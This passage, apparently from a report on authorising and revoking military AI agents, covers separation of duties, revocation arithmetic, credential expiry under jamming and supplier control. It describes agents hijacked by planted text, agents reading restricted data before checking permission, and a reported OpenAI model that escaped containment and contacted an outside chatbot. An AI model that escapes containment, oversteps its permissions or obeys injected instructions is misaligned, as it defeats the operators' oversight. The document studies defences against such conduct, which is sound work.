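| Sponsor | Head of the brigade's intelligence section | Apply for an entry; propose changes | Registrar, authorising official, revoking officer, auditor | The unit that wants the drones would judge its own request |
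| Registrar | Officer at army headquarters | Create, amend and close entries | Any other | The registrar could rewrite an entry to match what the drones already do |
| Authorising official | General outside the brigade | Grant, narrow or end an authorisation | Any other | An official who needs the drones tonight would find weak test results easier to accept |
| Commander | Brigade commander | Assign missions within the authorisation; suspend | Registrar, authorising official, revoking officer, auditor; operator in the same session | The commander bears the immediate cost of losing the drones |
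| Operator | Sergeant on the drone crew | Supervise the drones; break off an attack; suspend | Registrar, authorising official, revoking officer, auditor; commander in the same session | The operator could approve a mission and then carry it out unchecked |
| Revoking officer | Three duty officers outside the brigade | Suspend or revoke; with a colleague, lift a suspension | Any other | An officer who had granted the permission would have to admit a mistake to end it |
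| Auditor | Inspector outside the chain of command | Read entries and logs; change nothing | Any other | Auditors would be checking their own work |

The sponsor may also be the commander or the operator. All three want to use the drones, so none is much of a check on the others. In formal terms, the table contains three static constraints, each with n = 2. Each covers the registrar, authorising official, revoking officer and auditor, plus one of the sponsor, commander and operator. A dynamic constraint covers the commander and operator.

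Putting all seven roles in one set with n = 3 would let anyone hold any two of them. A sponsor could then authorise their own drones, which is the worst combination in the table.

NIST's catalogue of security controls supports the auditor's row. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* states that people who administer access should not also administer the auditing of that access. An authorising official who could edit the logs could hide a bad decision.

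These rules require at least eight people: a commander, an operator, a registrar, an authorising official, an auditor and three revoking officers. The commander or the operator also acts as sponsor. Only two of the eight have to belong to the brigade, and the other six can serve many agents. Even so, the full table, like the full register entry, is worth the effort only for agents with serious powers.

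The rules apply to individuals, so they don't prevent one office from employing both the sponsor and the registrar. Conflicts between offices need a different remedy.

### How many people must agree

Suppose that when the armed drones go wrong, each of the three revoking officers gives the order in time with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If any one of them may revoke the authorisation alone, revocation fails only when all three fail to act, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so it works in 99.2% of cases. If two must agree, revocation works when exactly two act (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384) or all three do (0.8³ = 0.512), which together make up 89.6% of cases.

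Suppose also that each officer has a 1% chance of ordering a revocation when nothing is wrong. The same arithmetic gives the last column.

| Officers who must agree | Needed revocation happens in time | Wrongful revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Requiring all three is clearly a bad idea, since nearly half of the faults would go unanswered. The choice between one and two depends on the costs. A second signature adds 9.6 percentage points to the chance of missing a real fault and takes about 2.94 points off the chance of a wrongful stop. Let p be the share of alarms in which the drones really are faulty. One officer should be enough if

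p × 0.096 × cost of a missed fault > (1 − p) × 0.0294 × cost of a wrongful stop

If half of all alarms are real, this holds as long as a missed fault is at least a third as harmful as a wrongful stop. If only one alarm in ten is real, a missed fault has to be about 2.8 times as harmful. A missed fault that lets drones attack fishing boats is easily that much worse than a wrongful stop that means a few hours without a patrol.

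One person should be able to stop the drones, but two should have to agree to restart them, because the dangerous mistake in a restart is returning faulty drones to service. If three officers each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing faulty drones, letting any one of them order a restart would put the drones back in the air in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.03% if two must agree. Requiring two officers sometimes keeps sound drones on the ground until the second one answers, but that delay is usually tolerable.

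One officer's order could suspend the drones, and the suspension could become a revocation when a second officer agrees. The drones would stop just as quickly, but a mistake would be easier to undo. The two-person rule should cover only stops for a suspected fault, because otherwise operators will avoid pausing the drones for ordinary reasons.

NIST's control on two-person approval, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, fits this division of roles. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

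The calculation holds only if the officers act independently. Suppose jamming cuts off all three at once in one case in ten, while each still acts in time 80% of the time overall. The chance that at least one acts then falls from 99.2% to about 90%. Similarly, if a false report misleads all three officers in 0.5% of cases, the two-person rule leads to wrongful revocation in at least 0.5% of cases, about seventeen times the figure in the table. Three officers who all rely on the same AI-written summary of the drones' behaviour are closer to one independent officer than to three. The officers should therefore work in different places and use different sources.

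The one-person rule can also fail when stopping the drones endangers troops. If the drones are protecting a patrol on the far bank, a wrongful stop could lead to as many deaths as a missed fault. When only one alarm in ten is real, a missed fault must do at least 2.8 times as much harm as a wrongful stop to justify letting one person stop the drones, so here two officers should have to agree. Alternatively, one officer could disable the warheads and leave the video running. Under a one-person rule, an enemy who steals one officer's login could also ground the drones, which is another reason to control the video separately.

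### Why roles made for employees fit agents badly

The US Army gives its cyber agents a work role and a job qualification record, much as it does for soldiers. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a financial institution that used an identity system built for employees to manage agents that checked applicants for a consumer credit product. The system could not tie an agent's login to one bounded task, so the agents ran on general service accounts with far more access than any single case needed.

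Access reviewers then found permissions that no role justified, because the roles had been designed for employees with defined duties. These excess permissions were a failure even though the reviewers had not caught an agent misusing its access, because the institution had to be able to show that an agent could not exceed its mandate.

An employee's role includes every permission the job might require in a year. That is tolerable for people because other things restrain them. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that they have professional judgment, supervisors and careers to lose. An agent has none of these incentives, and someone who plants an instruction can use every permission the agent holds for their own purposes.

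The remedy in the credit business was to route every tool use through one checkpoint, which verified that the tool belonged to the agent's workflow and attached the customer's case number. Guda and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, an auditor can establish from the case number alone whether the controls held. The proof fails if an agent can reach a tool by another route, and it does not cover an agent that uses a permitted tool for a bad purpose. The account comes from the people who deployed the agents, and the institution's records are confidential. Still, an army that gives agents employee-style roles should expect the same trouble, because a soldier's role is at least as broad as a clerk's.

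### Permissions for one task and a short time

One alternative is to treat the role as an upper limit and grant only the permissions the current task needs. The river agent's role might allow it to redirect three drones, but a request to watch one crossing until dawn would give it permission to redirect only one.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this on 600 written office tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions a task needs, then tested it on the other 100. Compared with giving an agent every permission, role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of risky access. Adding the model's predictions raised that to 84.4%.

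Despite this gain, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for use should keep this below 10%. These were also written office tasks, which are much tidier than a brigade's orders in a battle. An army could reduce the harm by setting different defaults, as Noyan did, so that the system grants harmless permissions and withholds dangerous ones when the classifier is unsure. The drone would then keep access to its camera but lose access to its warhead.

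*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a separate permission for each action. The agent proposes an action, and software outside the model checks it against a written policy. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a signed token that expires quickly. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must check the balance first.

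The software also checks where important details came from. If the payee's name appears only in a document the agent has read, and not in the user's instructions, the software blocks the payment. On the river, the same check could prevent a drone from going to coordinates that appear only in an intercepted message, since the enemy may have planted them.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system with two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks containing hidden text meant to hijack an agent. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in either collection. Under attack, the agents' success rate on their assigned tasks stayed within 4.18 percentage points of their rate without the controls. Each figure comes from a single run, with policies written for the tools in those tasks. A brigade would have to write its own policies, and wrongly classing a source as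 trusted would let an attack through.

The system also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused or abnormal action. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after two such actions and is cut off after three. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but an enemy could disable the river agent by planting messages that prompt it to make three forbidden requests.

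### Permissions that depend on context

What an agent should be allowed to do often depends on facts that change during a mission, such as where the drone is, who is nearby, or whether a supervisor is on duty. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this conditional delegation and gives the example of an email agent that may read an employee's mailbox only inside the company's network. It also describes authority that is valid only when several people approve it, which could enforce the two-person restart.

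Leaving such checks to the agent would be risky. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents in simulated office work establish that they have permission before they read restricted data. In one experiment, with 24 tasks and 1,728 runs, they often read the data first and checked afterwards. A neutral checklist removed nearly all of these premature reads, and every model then succeeded on at least 97.2% of the tasks with restricted data. The models could evidently apply the rule, but did not reliably do so unprompted. A checklist helps, but withholding the data until the check is complete is safer, because it works even when the agent skips a step.

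Context can also mislead an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, distinguishes information that may influence a decision from information that carries authority. An agent can look up an approved recipient's address in a trusted directory, but the directory cannot approve a new recipient. Likewise, the river agent may use a captured document to decide where to look, but the document should never widen what the agent is permitted to do there.

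The rules that agents follow also need to be current. In the credit business that Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team dropped a requirement for extra identity checks, but the agent kept imposing them while the new text still needed a human signature. Internal auditors, not the monitoring system, noticed the problem. When an army changes its rules of engagement, it needs to decide what its agents may do until someone has approved the new version for them.

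### Combinations and delegation

A role check examines one action at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the river agent may read the routes of friendly patrols and send questions to a civilian weather service. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let a hijacked agent send the patrol routes to a computer outside the army. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this by applying dynamic separation of duties to actions instead of roles. Its method records what an agent has done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

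Muruaga also limits what agents can pass on to helpers. A helper gets only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both its parent and its own role allow. It is also bound by all of its parent's forbidden combinations, along with any of its own. Authority therefore never grows as it is passed down. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proves by induction that if every step only narrows authority and a trusted checkpoint verifies this, no helper, however far down the chain, can exceed the original grant.

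These proofs don't cover every way that helpers' authority can add up. If the river agent may redirect drones 30 times an hour and gives each of three helpers the same allowance, no helper has more authority than its parent, yet together they can redirect drones 90 times an hour. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the helpers' combined allowances stay within what the parent has left. A helper's permission must also expire no later than its parent's. A helper that needs broader authority must get it from someone entitled to grant it, not from the parent agent.

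Muruaga tested the design on 3,154 cases, most of them hijacking attempts from public collections, and ran 99 separate scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly after the agent's first legitimate action, so that the results did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of data thefts fell from between 75% and 100% to zero, but 12.1% of attempts to manipulate records or settings still succeeded. The controls also lowered the agents' success rate at their proper tasks by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points. The design protects against dangerous combinations only if someone has listed them all, which would be difficult for a brigade with dozens of tools.

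*Access Control for Agentic AI* cites another system that verified 5,400 computer-generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per step. That is fast enough for a drone, but generated chains test the software's logic, not its behaviour in the field. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that narrowing authority at each step is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. It is still a sensible default for armed forces, because the alternative is a helper with powers that no official approved. Narrowing authority does not ensure that a helper uses its powers well, since one that may redirect only a single drone can still follow the wrong boat.

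### Authorisation that lasts while the evidence holds

Permissions also need to change after an official has granted them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of them let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given, although most of the commercial agents it examined did.

Shajari proposes to tie an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. An official first sets an upper limit on that authority, and within it the agent may do only what current evidence supports. The system treats whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the current situation as separate questions. The brigade's tests on fishing boats all took place in clear weather, so in fog the results are still valid but no longer apply. The drones could then lose permission to attack but keep permission to watch, even though nobody had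 changed the software or found a fault.

Each change in authority gets a new number, and every approved action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. If the system approved an attack under number 41 and fog then caused a change in authority that raised the number to 42, the weapon's controls would reject the attack as out of date. The check is needed because an order can wait in a queue while the conditions for its approval change.

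Shajari tested the idea on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The official ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence supported $10,000 in normal markets. When market conditions went beyond what the evidence covered, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and ended the agent's authority to trade on its own. It restored the earlier limits when the market returned to normal. In other tests, it blocked an order approved before a cut and correctly ignored a change to a dashboard's colours. Two policies applied to the same evidence produced different limits, $1,000 and $5,000, so people still have to decide how much risk the evidence justifies.

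These were scripted tests of one program by its designer. They did not involve a real broker, delegation between agents, or an agent whose behaviour deteriorated. They also did not show that the system would detect a change it had not been set up to monitor. If the brigade listed fog but not smoke, the drones would keep their authority to attack in smoke. If it listed both, the enemy could remove that authority with smoke grenades. This weakness may be acceptable, but the authorising official should know about it.

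The army can use both automatic recovery and the rule that two people must agree to a restart, though they seem to conflict, if it applies them to different events. When the fog lifts, the drones return to conditions that an official has already approved, so their authority can return automatically. When an officer has stopped them for a suspected fault, two people should still have to agree, because better weather doesn't show that the fault has been repaired.

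## When to restrict or revoke an agent, and how the order reaches it

After approving an agent, an armed force must notice when the reasons for approval no longer hold, decide how much authority to withdraw, and make the withdrawal take effect. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. On 20 September 2026 an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in its containment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

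### Events that call for a decision

The table applies five common triggers to the river agent.

| Trigger | Example | Immediate effect | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The ninety days end | All permissions lapse automatically | The authorising official, if the brigade applies again |
| Failed test | A repeat trial gives 31 errors in 1,000 boats, above the 2% limit | The agent loses every permission that relied on the trial | The authorising official |
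| Incident | A drone follows a boat into a town | An operator, commander or revoking officer suspends the agent | The revoking officers |
| Changed mission | The brigade moves to a city | The agent may not start the new task | The registrar and the authorising official |
| Legal finding | Lawyers conclude that tracking fishermen is unlawful | Every brigade's copies lose that permission | The authorising official |

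A supplier's withdrawal of the underlying model would also force a decision, though the army would not control its timing.

Expiry is the easiest trigger to apply because nobody has to accuse the agent or its sponsor of anything. The main danger is that officials renew authorisations without reviewing them. A warning two weeks before the end date would give testers time to repeat the important trials.

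A test trigger needs a threshold set in advance. Suppose a sergeant checks the river agent's labels for 200 fishing boats each week and suspends the agent if nine or more are wrong. An agent at its 2% error limit would reach nine errors in about 2% of weeks, so false alarms would be rare. But an agent whose error rate had risen to 5% would reach nine in only 67% of weeks. A threshold of seven would catch that agent in 88% of weeks, but it would also suspend an agent at the 2% limit in 11% of weeks.

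Incidents are harder because little evidence is available when the decision has to be made. The American military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the shooting down of a Navy jet in 2003, according to a December 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database. An agent can't keep its full powers during an investigation that long, so suspicion has to be enough to suspend it.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this sort for its own training runs and evaluations in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, so those who want to continue have to produce the evidence. Half an hour is far too long for an armed drone. The army could disable the warhead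 as soon as an alert arrives and give staff the half hour to decide about the video.

A change of mission may produce no alert, since the agent can work as before in a place where nobody tested it. Section 3(g) of the HALO Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would require continuous monitoring for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests or a new legal review. The section does not specify whether the weapon must stop operating until the tests or review are finished.

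### A score that adjusts permissions during a mission

Control over an agent can also weaken gradually, without any single event that would justify a suspension. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes to measure this with a Control Quality Score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how well people control a group of agents at a given moment. The score is the lowest of six measures:

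CQS(t) = min(n₁(t), n₂(t), n₃(t), n₄(t), n₅(t), n₆(t))

Software outside the agents' control then sets their permissions according to the score:

- **Above 0.8:** The mission continues normally.
- **0.6 to 0.8:** The agents check in more often, and people watch them more closely.
- **0.4 to just under 0.6:** The agents may take only reversible actions.
- **0.2 to just under 0.4:** The agents may only protect themselves and hold position, and they need explicit permission for each action.
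- **Below 0.2:** The agents carry out a fixed safe routine, such as returning to base or powering down.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The table gives the values for the first 33 minutes.

| Measure | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁: how closely the agents' reading of instructions matches what operators meant | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
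| n₂: how much of an ordered change in behaviour actually happens | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| n₃: how closely the agents' confidence in key judgments matches the operator's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| n₄: how much remains of the budget for irreversible actions | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| n₅: how recently the agents and the operator confirmed a check-in | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| n₆: what share of the drones respond correctly and follow their orders | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
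| **Overall score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

At minute 23 an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data. Three of them become confident that a valuable target is near the crossing, a conclusion the operator has not accepted. The score falls to 0.64, and the commander orders more frequent check-ins. At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target, but one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then erases the conclusions that drone drew from the false data. By minute 45 the score is 0.86, and normal operation resumes.

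Taking the lowest measure has a clear advantage over averaging here. Averaging the six values at minute 28 would have given 0.78, leaving the drones two steps from the level next to the safe routine and free to take irreversible actions. But any one faulty measurement can restrict the whole group. If each measure had an independent 2% chance of reading far too low, at least one would do so about 11% of the time.

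### Who sets the thresholds

The example treats one of the measures inconsistently. At minute 28 the drone made 40% of the ordered change, but the calculation counts this as 0.67, which is 0.4 divided by 0.6, the minimum that Sahoo sets for moderate corrections. The calculation uses the raw values for minutes 0 and 33, 0.92 and 0.88, without dividing them. If it had also used the raw value for minute 28, the overall score would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58. A score below 0.40 would have confined the drones to holding position.

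Dividing every value by 0.6 would also be consistent, and would leave the score at 0.58. But Sahoo requires large corrections to achieve 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 gives a score of 0.44. The drone behaves the same way in every version, so how close it comes to losing most of its freedom depends only on the divisor.

The budget for irreversible actions raises a similar problem. Each action uses up some of the budget, depending on how hard it is to undo, and the budget does not refill over time. It stands at 0.71 at minute 33, but the overall score at minute 45 is 0.86, which requires every measure to be at least 0.86. The commander must therefore have reset the count or enlarged the budget, and Sahoo's account of the mission mentions neither. If the 0.71 refers to one drone's budget of 5.0 units, the commander would have had to more than double that budget.

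Whoever sets these numbers therefore has authority over the drones, even if they are not the authorising official. Sahoo lets procurement agencies set the pass marks for tests, and lets commanders set the budget and the frequency of check-ins. A commander whose drones are about to lose permissions during an operation could keep them working by raising the budget. The authorising official should set the divisors, the thresholds and the maximum budget, and the register should record every change to them.

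The thresholds are proposals, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real behaviour. No trial has shown that drones with a score of 0.58 cause more harm than drones with a score of 0.64. Sahoo also warns that an enemy could lower the score to disable the drones, and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them within approved limits. That would make an attack harder to plan, but it would also make it harder for the commander to predict when the drones will stop, so the commander should at least know the limits. Until someone has tested the score in the field, it would be safer to use it to warn people and restrict agents than to decide when a restricted agent is fit to resume.

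### How a revocation takes effect

A revocation order has to reach whatever checks the agent's credential, such as the drones' control system, but it does not have to reach the agent itself. Once that system has recorded the credential as revoked, any further commands from the agent have no effect.

With a **revocation list**, a central office publishes the numbers of all cancelled credentials and signs the list so that nobody can forge it. Each control system downloads a copy at intervals and checks commands against it. The check works without a connection, but only for revocations made before the last download. If the control system updates its list every ten minutes, an agent that acts every 30 seconds could take up to 20 actions after its revocation. If the enemy blocks the next download, the agent could continue for much longer, unless the list expires.

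With a **live status check**, the control system checks the credential with the central office before each action. A revocation order takes effect almost at once but, as with AULA's register, an enemy could ground the drones by jamming the connection. If the control system allowed actions without a reply, jamming would instead defeat the revocation.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system of this kind that OpenAI built for its own models. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it does not. The delay occurs because the software relies on a temporary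 copy of recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it until service returns.

An armed force could use the same design for agents in its own data centres, including most that defend networks or draft documents. It would work less well at the front, where refusing every request during a failure could leave a patrol without cover. The 35 seconds is also only the last part of the delay, because under the August rule that Fortune described, up to an hour could pass between detecting a problem and ordering a pause. An agent that acts every 30 seconds would take 120 actions in that hour, and only one or two more in the final 35 seconds.

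When an agent has **short-lived credentials**, an official revokes its authority by refusing to renew them. The old credential expires without anyone having to send the drones a message. This suits agents that may lose contact, but the army has to choose how long each credential lasts.

### Agents that cannot be reached

Suppose each armed drone carries its own copy of the agent and its own control system, so that jamming cuts off both. An official revokes one drone's authority just after it has renewed its credential. If credentials last for time L and the agent acts once every interval a, it can take up to L/a more actions before the credential expires. At one action every 30 seconds, that is up to 30 actions with 15-minute credentials and up to four with 2-minute credentials.

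The short credentials are much worse for the loyal drones. If the enemy jams the area for ten minutes, they all lose their authority within two minutes and stay disabled for at least eight more.

How often the drones renew their credentials also matters. If they renew a 15-minute credential only when it runs out, about two-thirds of them will lose authority during a ten-minute jamming, because their credentials had less than ten minutes left when the jamming began. If they renew every minute while they have contact, all of them will keep their authority. For every drone to keep its authority, credentials must last at least as long as the jamming plus the time between renewals.

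| Credential, renewed every minute | Most actions after revocation | Effect of a ten-minute jamming on loyal drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 | All lose authority for at least eight minutes |
| 11 minutes | 22 | All keep authority |
| 15 minutes | 30 | All keep authority |

An army that wants its drones to withstand ten minutes of jamming must therefore accept up to 22 further actions from a drone it has tried to stop. No choice of lifetime removes this conflict, but the army can reduce the danger by giving different permissions different lifetimes. Thirty more photographs of the river will rarely hurt anyone, but one more attack might, so the permission to watch could last for hours and the permission to attack for two minutes. During jamming, the drones could then keep watching after their permission to attack had expired.

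A limit on the number of actions also helps, because a drone can count its own actions without contact. In Sahoo's example, each drone has 5.0 units for irreversible actions, and a completely irreversible action uses 1.0, so a drone would have to stop for human approval after five such actions. The eight drones also share a limit of 25 units. But if jamming separates them, they cannot track their combined total and could use 40 units. To guarantee the shared limit, the commander would have to cut each drone's allowance to about three units before the mission.

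The control system needs an accurate clock to tell when an agent's credential has expired. Many drones take the time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can fake. A false time could keep a cancelled credential working past its expiry or end a valid one early, so the control system needs a separate clock that the agent cannot change. A revocation order can also reach a drone by another route, such as through a nearby drone that still has contact. If an official has signed the order cryptographically, the receiving drone can verify it without relying on the drone that passed it on.

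### What an agent should do next

An agent may lose its authority while it is flying a drone or partway through a change to a network. Stopping immediately could be dangerous, so the authorisation should specify a fallback for each case. The fallback for lost contact, which is not evidence of a fault, should differ from the fallback for suspension or revocation over a suspected fault.

| Agent | If contact is lost | If an officer suspends or revokes it |
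|---|---|---|
| Unarmed river drone | Keeps watching until its credential expires, then flies home | Flies home or lands, under an operator or a simple autopilot |
| Armed river drone | Chooses no new targets, keeps watching, then flies home | Disarms its warhead and goes to an agreed landing place |
| Gun that defends a base against missiles | Keeps defending under the operator on site | Fires only when that operator approves each shot |
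| Network-defence agent | Finishes or undoes its current change, then makes no new ones | Stops, and a person completes or reverses the change |

Holding position keeps a drone available if contact returns soon, but it drains the battery and may end with the enemy capturing the aircraft. Flying home avoids that, though a drone on a predictable route can lead the enemy to its base, and friendly air defences may mistake it for an attacker. A simple autopilot with fixed rules should fly the drone once its agent is suspended, since a suspect agent shouldn't be trusted to fly it back safely.

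The most difficult case is restricting or revoking an agent in the middle of a defensive task. If a missile is seconds away from a base, stopping a gun with a suspected fault could lead to more deaths than letting it fire. But "defensive" needs a narrow definition, such as shooting at incoming missiles over a marked area. Otherwise a drone's attack on a vehicle near a friendly patrol could count as defensive.

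Section 3(f) of the HALO Act would set a minimum rule for weapons on uncrewed platforms. When communications are degraded or lost, the weapon must not select and engage a target unless an authorised operator has already selected it. A river drone that lost contact could complete an attack on a truck the sergeant had already chosen, but could not select and attack another on its own.

Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely because enemies jam radio links. Under the bill's rule, a drone may choose targets only while it has good communications, which makes it much less useful than its designers intended. But nobody can correct or recall a drone that has lost contact. The rule seems right on a river that civilians use, though it would be harder to justify over an empty stretch of sea.

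The bill's exceptions make its reach uncertain. Section 10(c) exempts certain defensive systems when there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot and no death or serious injury is foreseeable. It lists systems that defend against incoming munitions, and then "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defence against enemy drones, but the U.S. Senate text could exempt drones themselves in those circumstances.

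### One copy, one version or a whole class

An officer who stops an agent must also decide how far the order extends. If one river drone has a damaged camera, revoking that copy's credential is enough. If the fault lies in version 4.2 of the model, it affects all 200 copies. The 60 copies in the ten brigades should lose their power to redirect drones, but the training school's 120 copies could keep running because they only watch recorded video. A broader order covers a whole class of agents, such as all those that rely on the key a supplier uses to sign its software. If an enemy stole that key, the army would have to stop every agent in the class, whatever its version.

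Copies of an agent run the same software, so they are more likely to share a fault than trucks of the same model, which aren't usually all grounded when one breaks down. If one copy mistakes a fishing boat for a landing craft, testers can often find out quickly whether others share the fault by playing the same video to several of them. If most make the same mistake, the fault is probably in the version. Testers should repeat the test a few times, since the same model can give different answers to the same input.

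Until the result arrives, the officer could stop the one copy entirely and withdraw only the dangerous permissions from the rest. In Sahoo's example, all eight drones lost the power to take irreversible actions because one had failed to follow an order. That is reasonable for a few minutes, while nobody knows how far the false data has spread. Applied to ten brigades, the same precaution would give an enemy a reason to provoke a fault in one drone, because doing so would weaken the defence of the whole border.

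According to TechSpot, OpenAI responded to its September incident by temporarily stopping training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until it had checked its fixes. The stop across the whole class allowed time to look for shared faults. OpenAI permanently ended training only for the model that had escaped containment, and planned a fresh run instead.

### Who may reinstate an agent

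Who may restore an agent's authority should depend on why the agent lost it. After a loss of contact, permissions can return automatically once the drone has collected any revocation orders it missed. The two-officer rule for restarts applies only after a suspension for a suspected fault. A revoked agent needs a new approval from the authorising official, based on new tests. The sponsor can supply evidence at any stage but should not decide whether to restore authority.

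Under section 3(c) of the HALO Act, a weapon that breaks off an attack may not begin another until its operator and commander have assessed what went wrong and recommended changes. That is sensible for a single attack that ran out of time. But if the same weapon keeps failing, the operator and commander are judging a weapon they also need back, so after the second or third failure an outside officer should decide whether it may attack again.

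Sahoo's score would restore permissions faster than these rules allow. The drone that only partly followed the commander's order at minute 28 was back in normal operation 17 minutes later, on the evidence of one later correction that worked almost fully and a check-in at which the commander verified the state of every drone. The other seven drones could reasonably resume then, but the one that had partly followed the order should have stayed restricted until someone outside the mission had examined it. That would require a separate score for each drone.

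When a whole version returns to service, one brigade should use it for a few days before the other nine. Tests may have missed the conditions that caused the original fault, and a mistake by six copies is easier to contain than one by sixty. Each copy should receive a new credential, so that an old credential left on a damaged drone stays useless.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows how partly withdrawing automatic firing can go wrong. Its computer can identify a target and launch a missile, though Patriot is not an AI agent. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who led the service's later work on operator vigilance, describes these modes and what happened during the invasion of Iraq.

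The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, found that crews had operated Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements in which American Patriot units fired hit friendly aircraft.

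In the first of these, Patriot misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down, killing both crew members. Commanders then ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people time to check the target again.

Later, interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted the launchers prepared, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

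The Defense Science Board's public summary confirms both misclassifications and the largely automatic operation. It adds that the link between a battery and its battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. It does not mention the standby order or the officer's words, and the full report is secret. Those details therefore rest on Hawley's account, which is well informed but appeared 14 years after the event.

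If the account is right, commanders had blocked the launchers without withdrawing the permission to fire automatically. Removing the block then restored that permission without anyone deciding to restore it. The same could happen on the river if an officer stopped the armed drones by disconnecting their control link and an engineer later reconnected it to install an update. A restart order should therefore list each permission it restores, and automatic attack should always need a separate decision.

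Operational tests before the war had already given grounds for a restriction by showing that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley found that software updates had not fully fixed the problem and that the crews' training had not included information about it. The failed tests led to no restriction on automatic firing.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, let them fire only when it specifically authorised a shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so the order in effect stopped Patriot from defending against them. No more ballistic missiles came. If they had, the order could have done serious harm, since the Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine earlier missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one.

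The board recommended more oversight and control by operators, which would require new software, displays and training. A narrower restriction that forbade automatic fire against aircraft but still allowed it against ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified its track as a ballistic missile. A partial suspension is safe only if it does not depend on the function that is failing. If the river agent labels fishing boats as military craft, an order not to follow fishing boats will not protect the fishermen.

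## Whether the supplier may restrict or withdraw an agent

The company that supplies a military agent's underlying model can also restrict or withdraw the agent. How far it can do so depends mainly on whose computers run the model. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed bitterly how much control a supplier should have.

### What a supplier can control

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that runs on separate software. If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers and the brigade sends requests over a network, the supplier can refuse a request from the brigade or close its account. Once the army has the weights on its own computers, the supplier loses most of that power.

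| Method | How it limits the customer | On the military's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | The promise still binds, but the supplier cannot see whether the customer keeps it |
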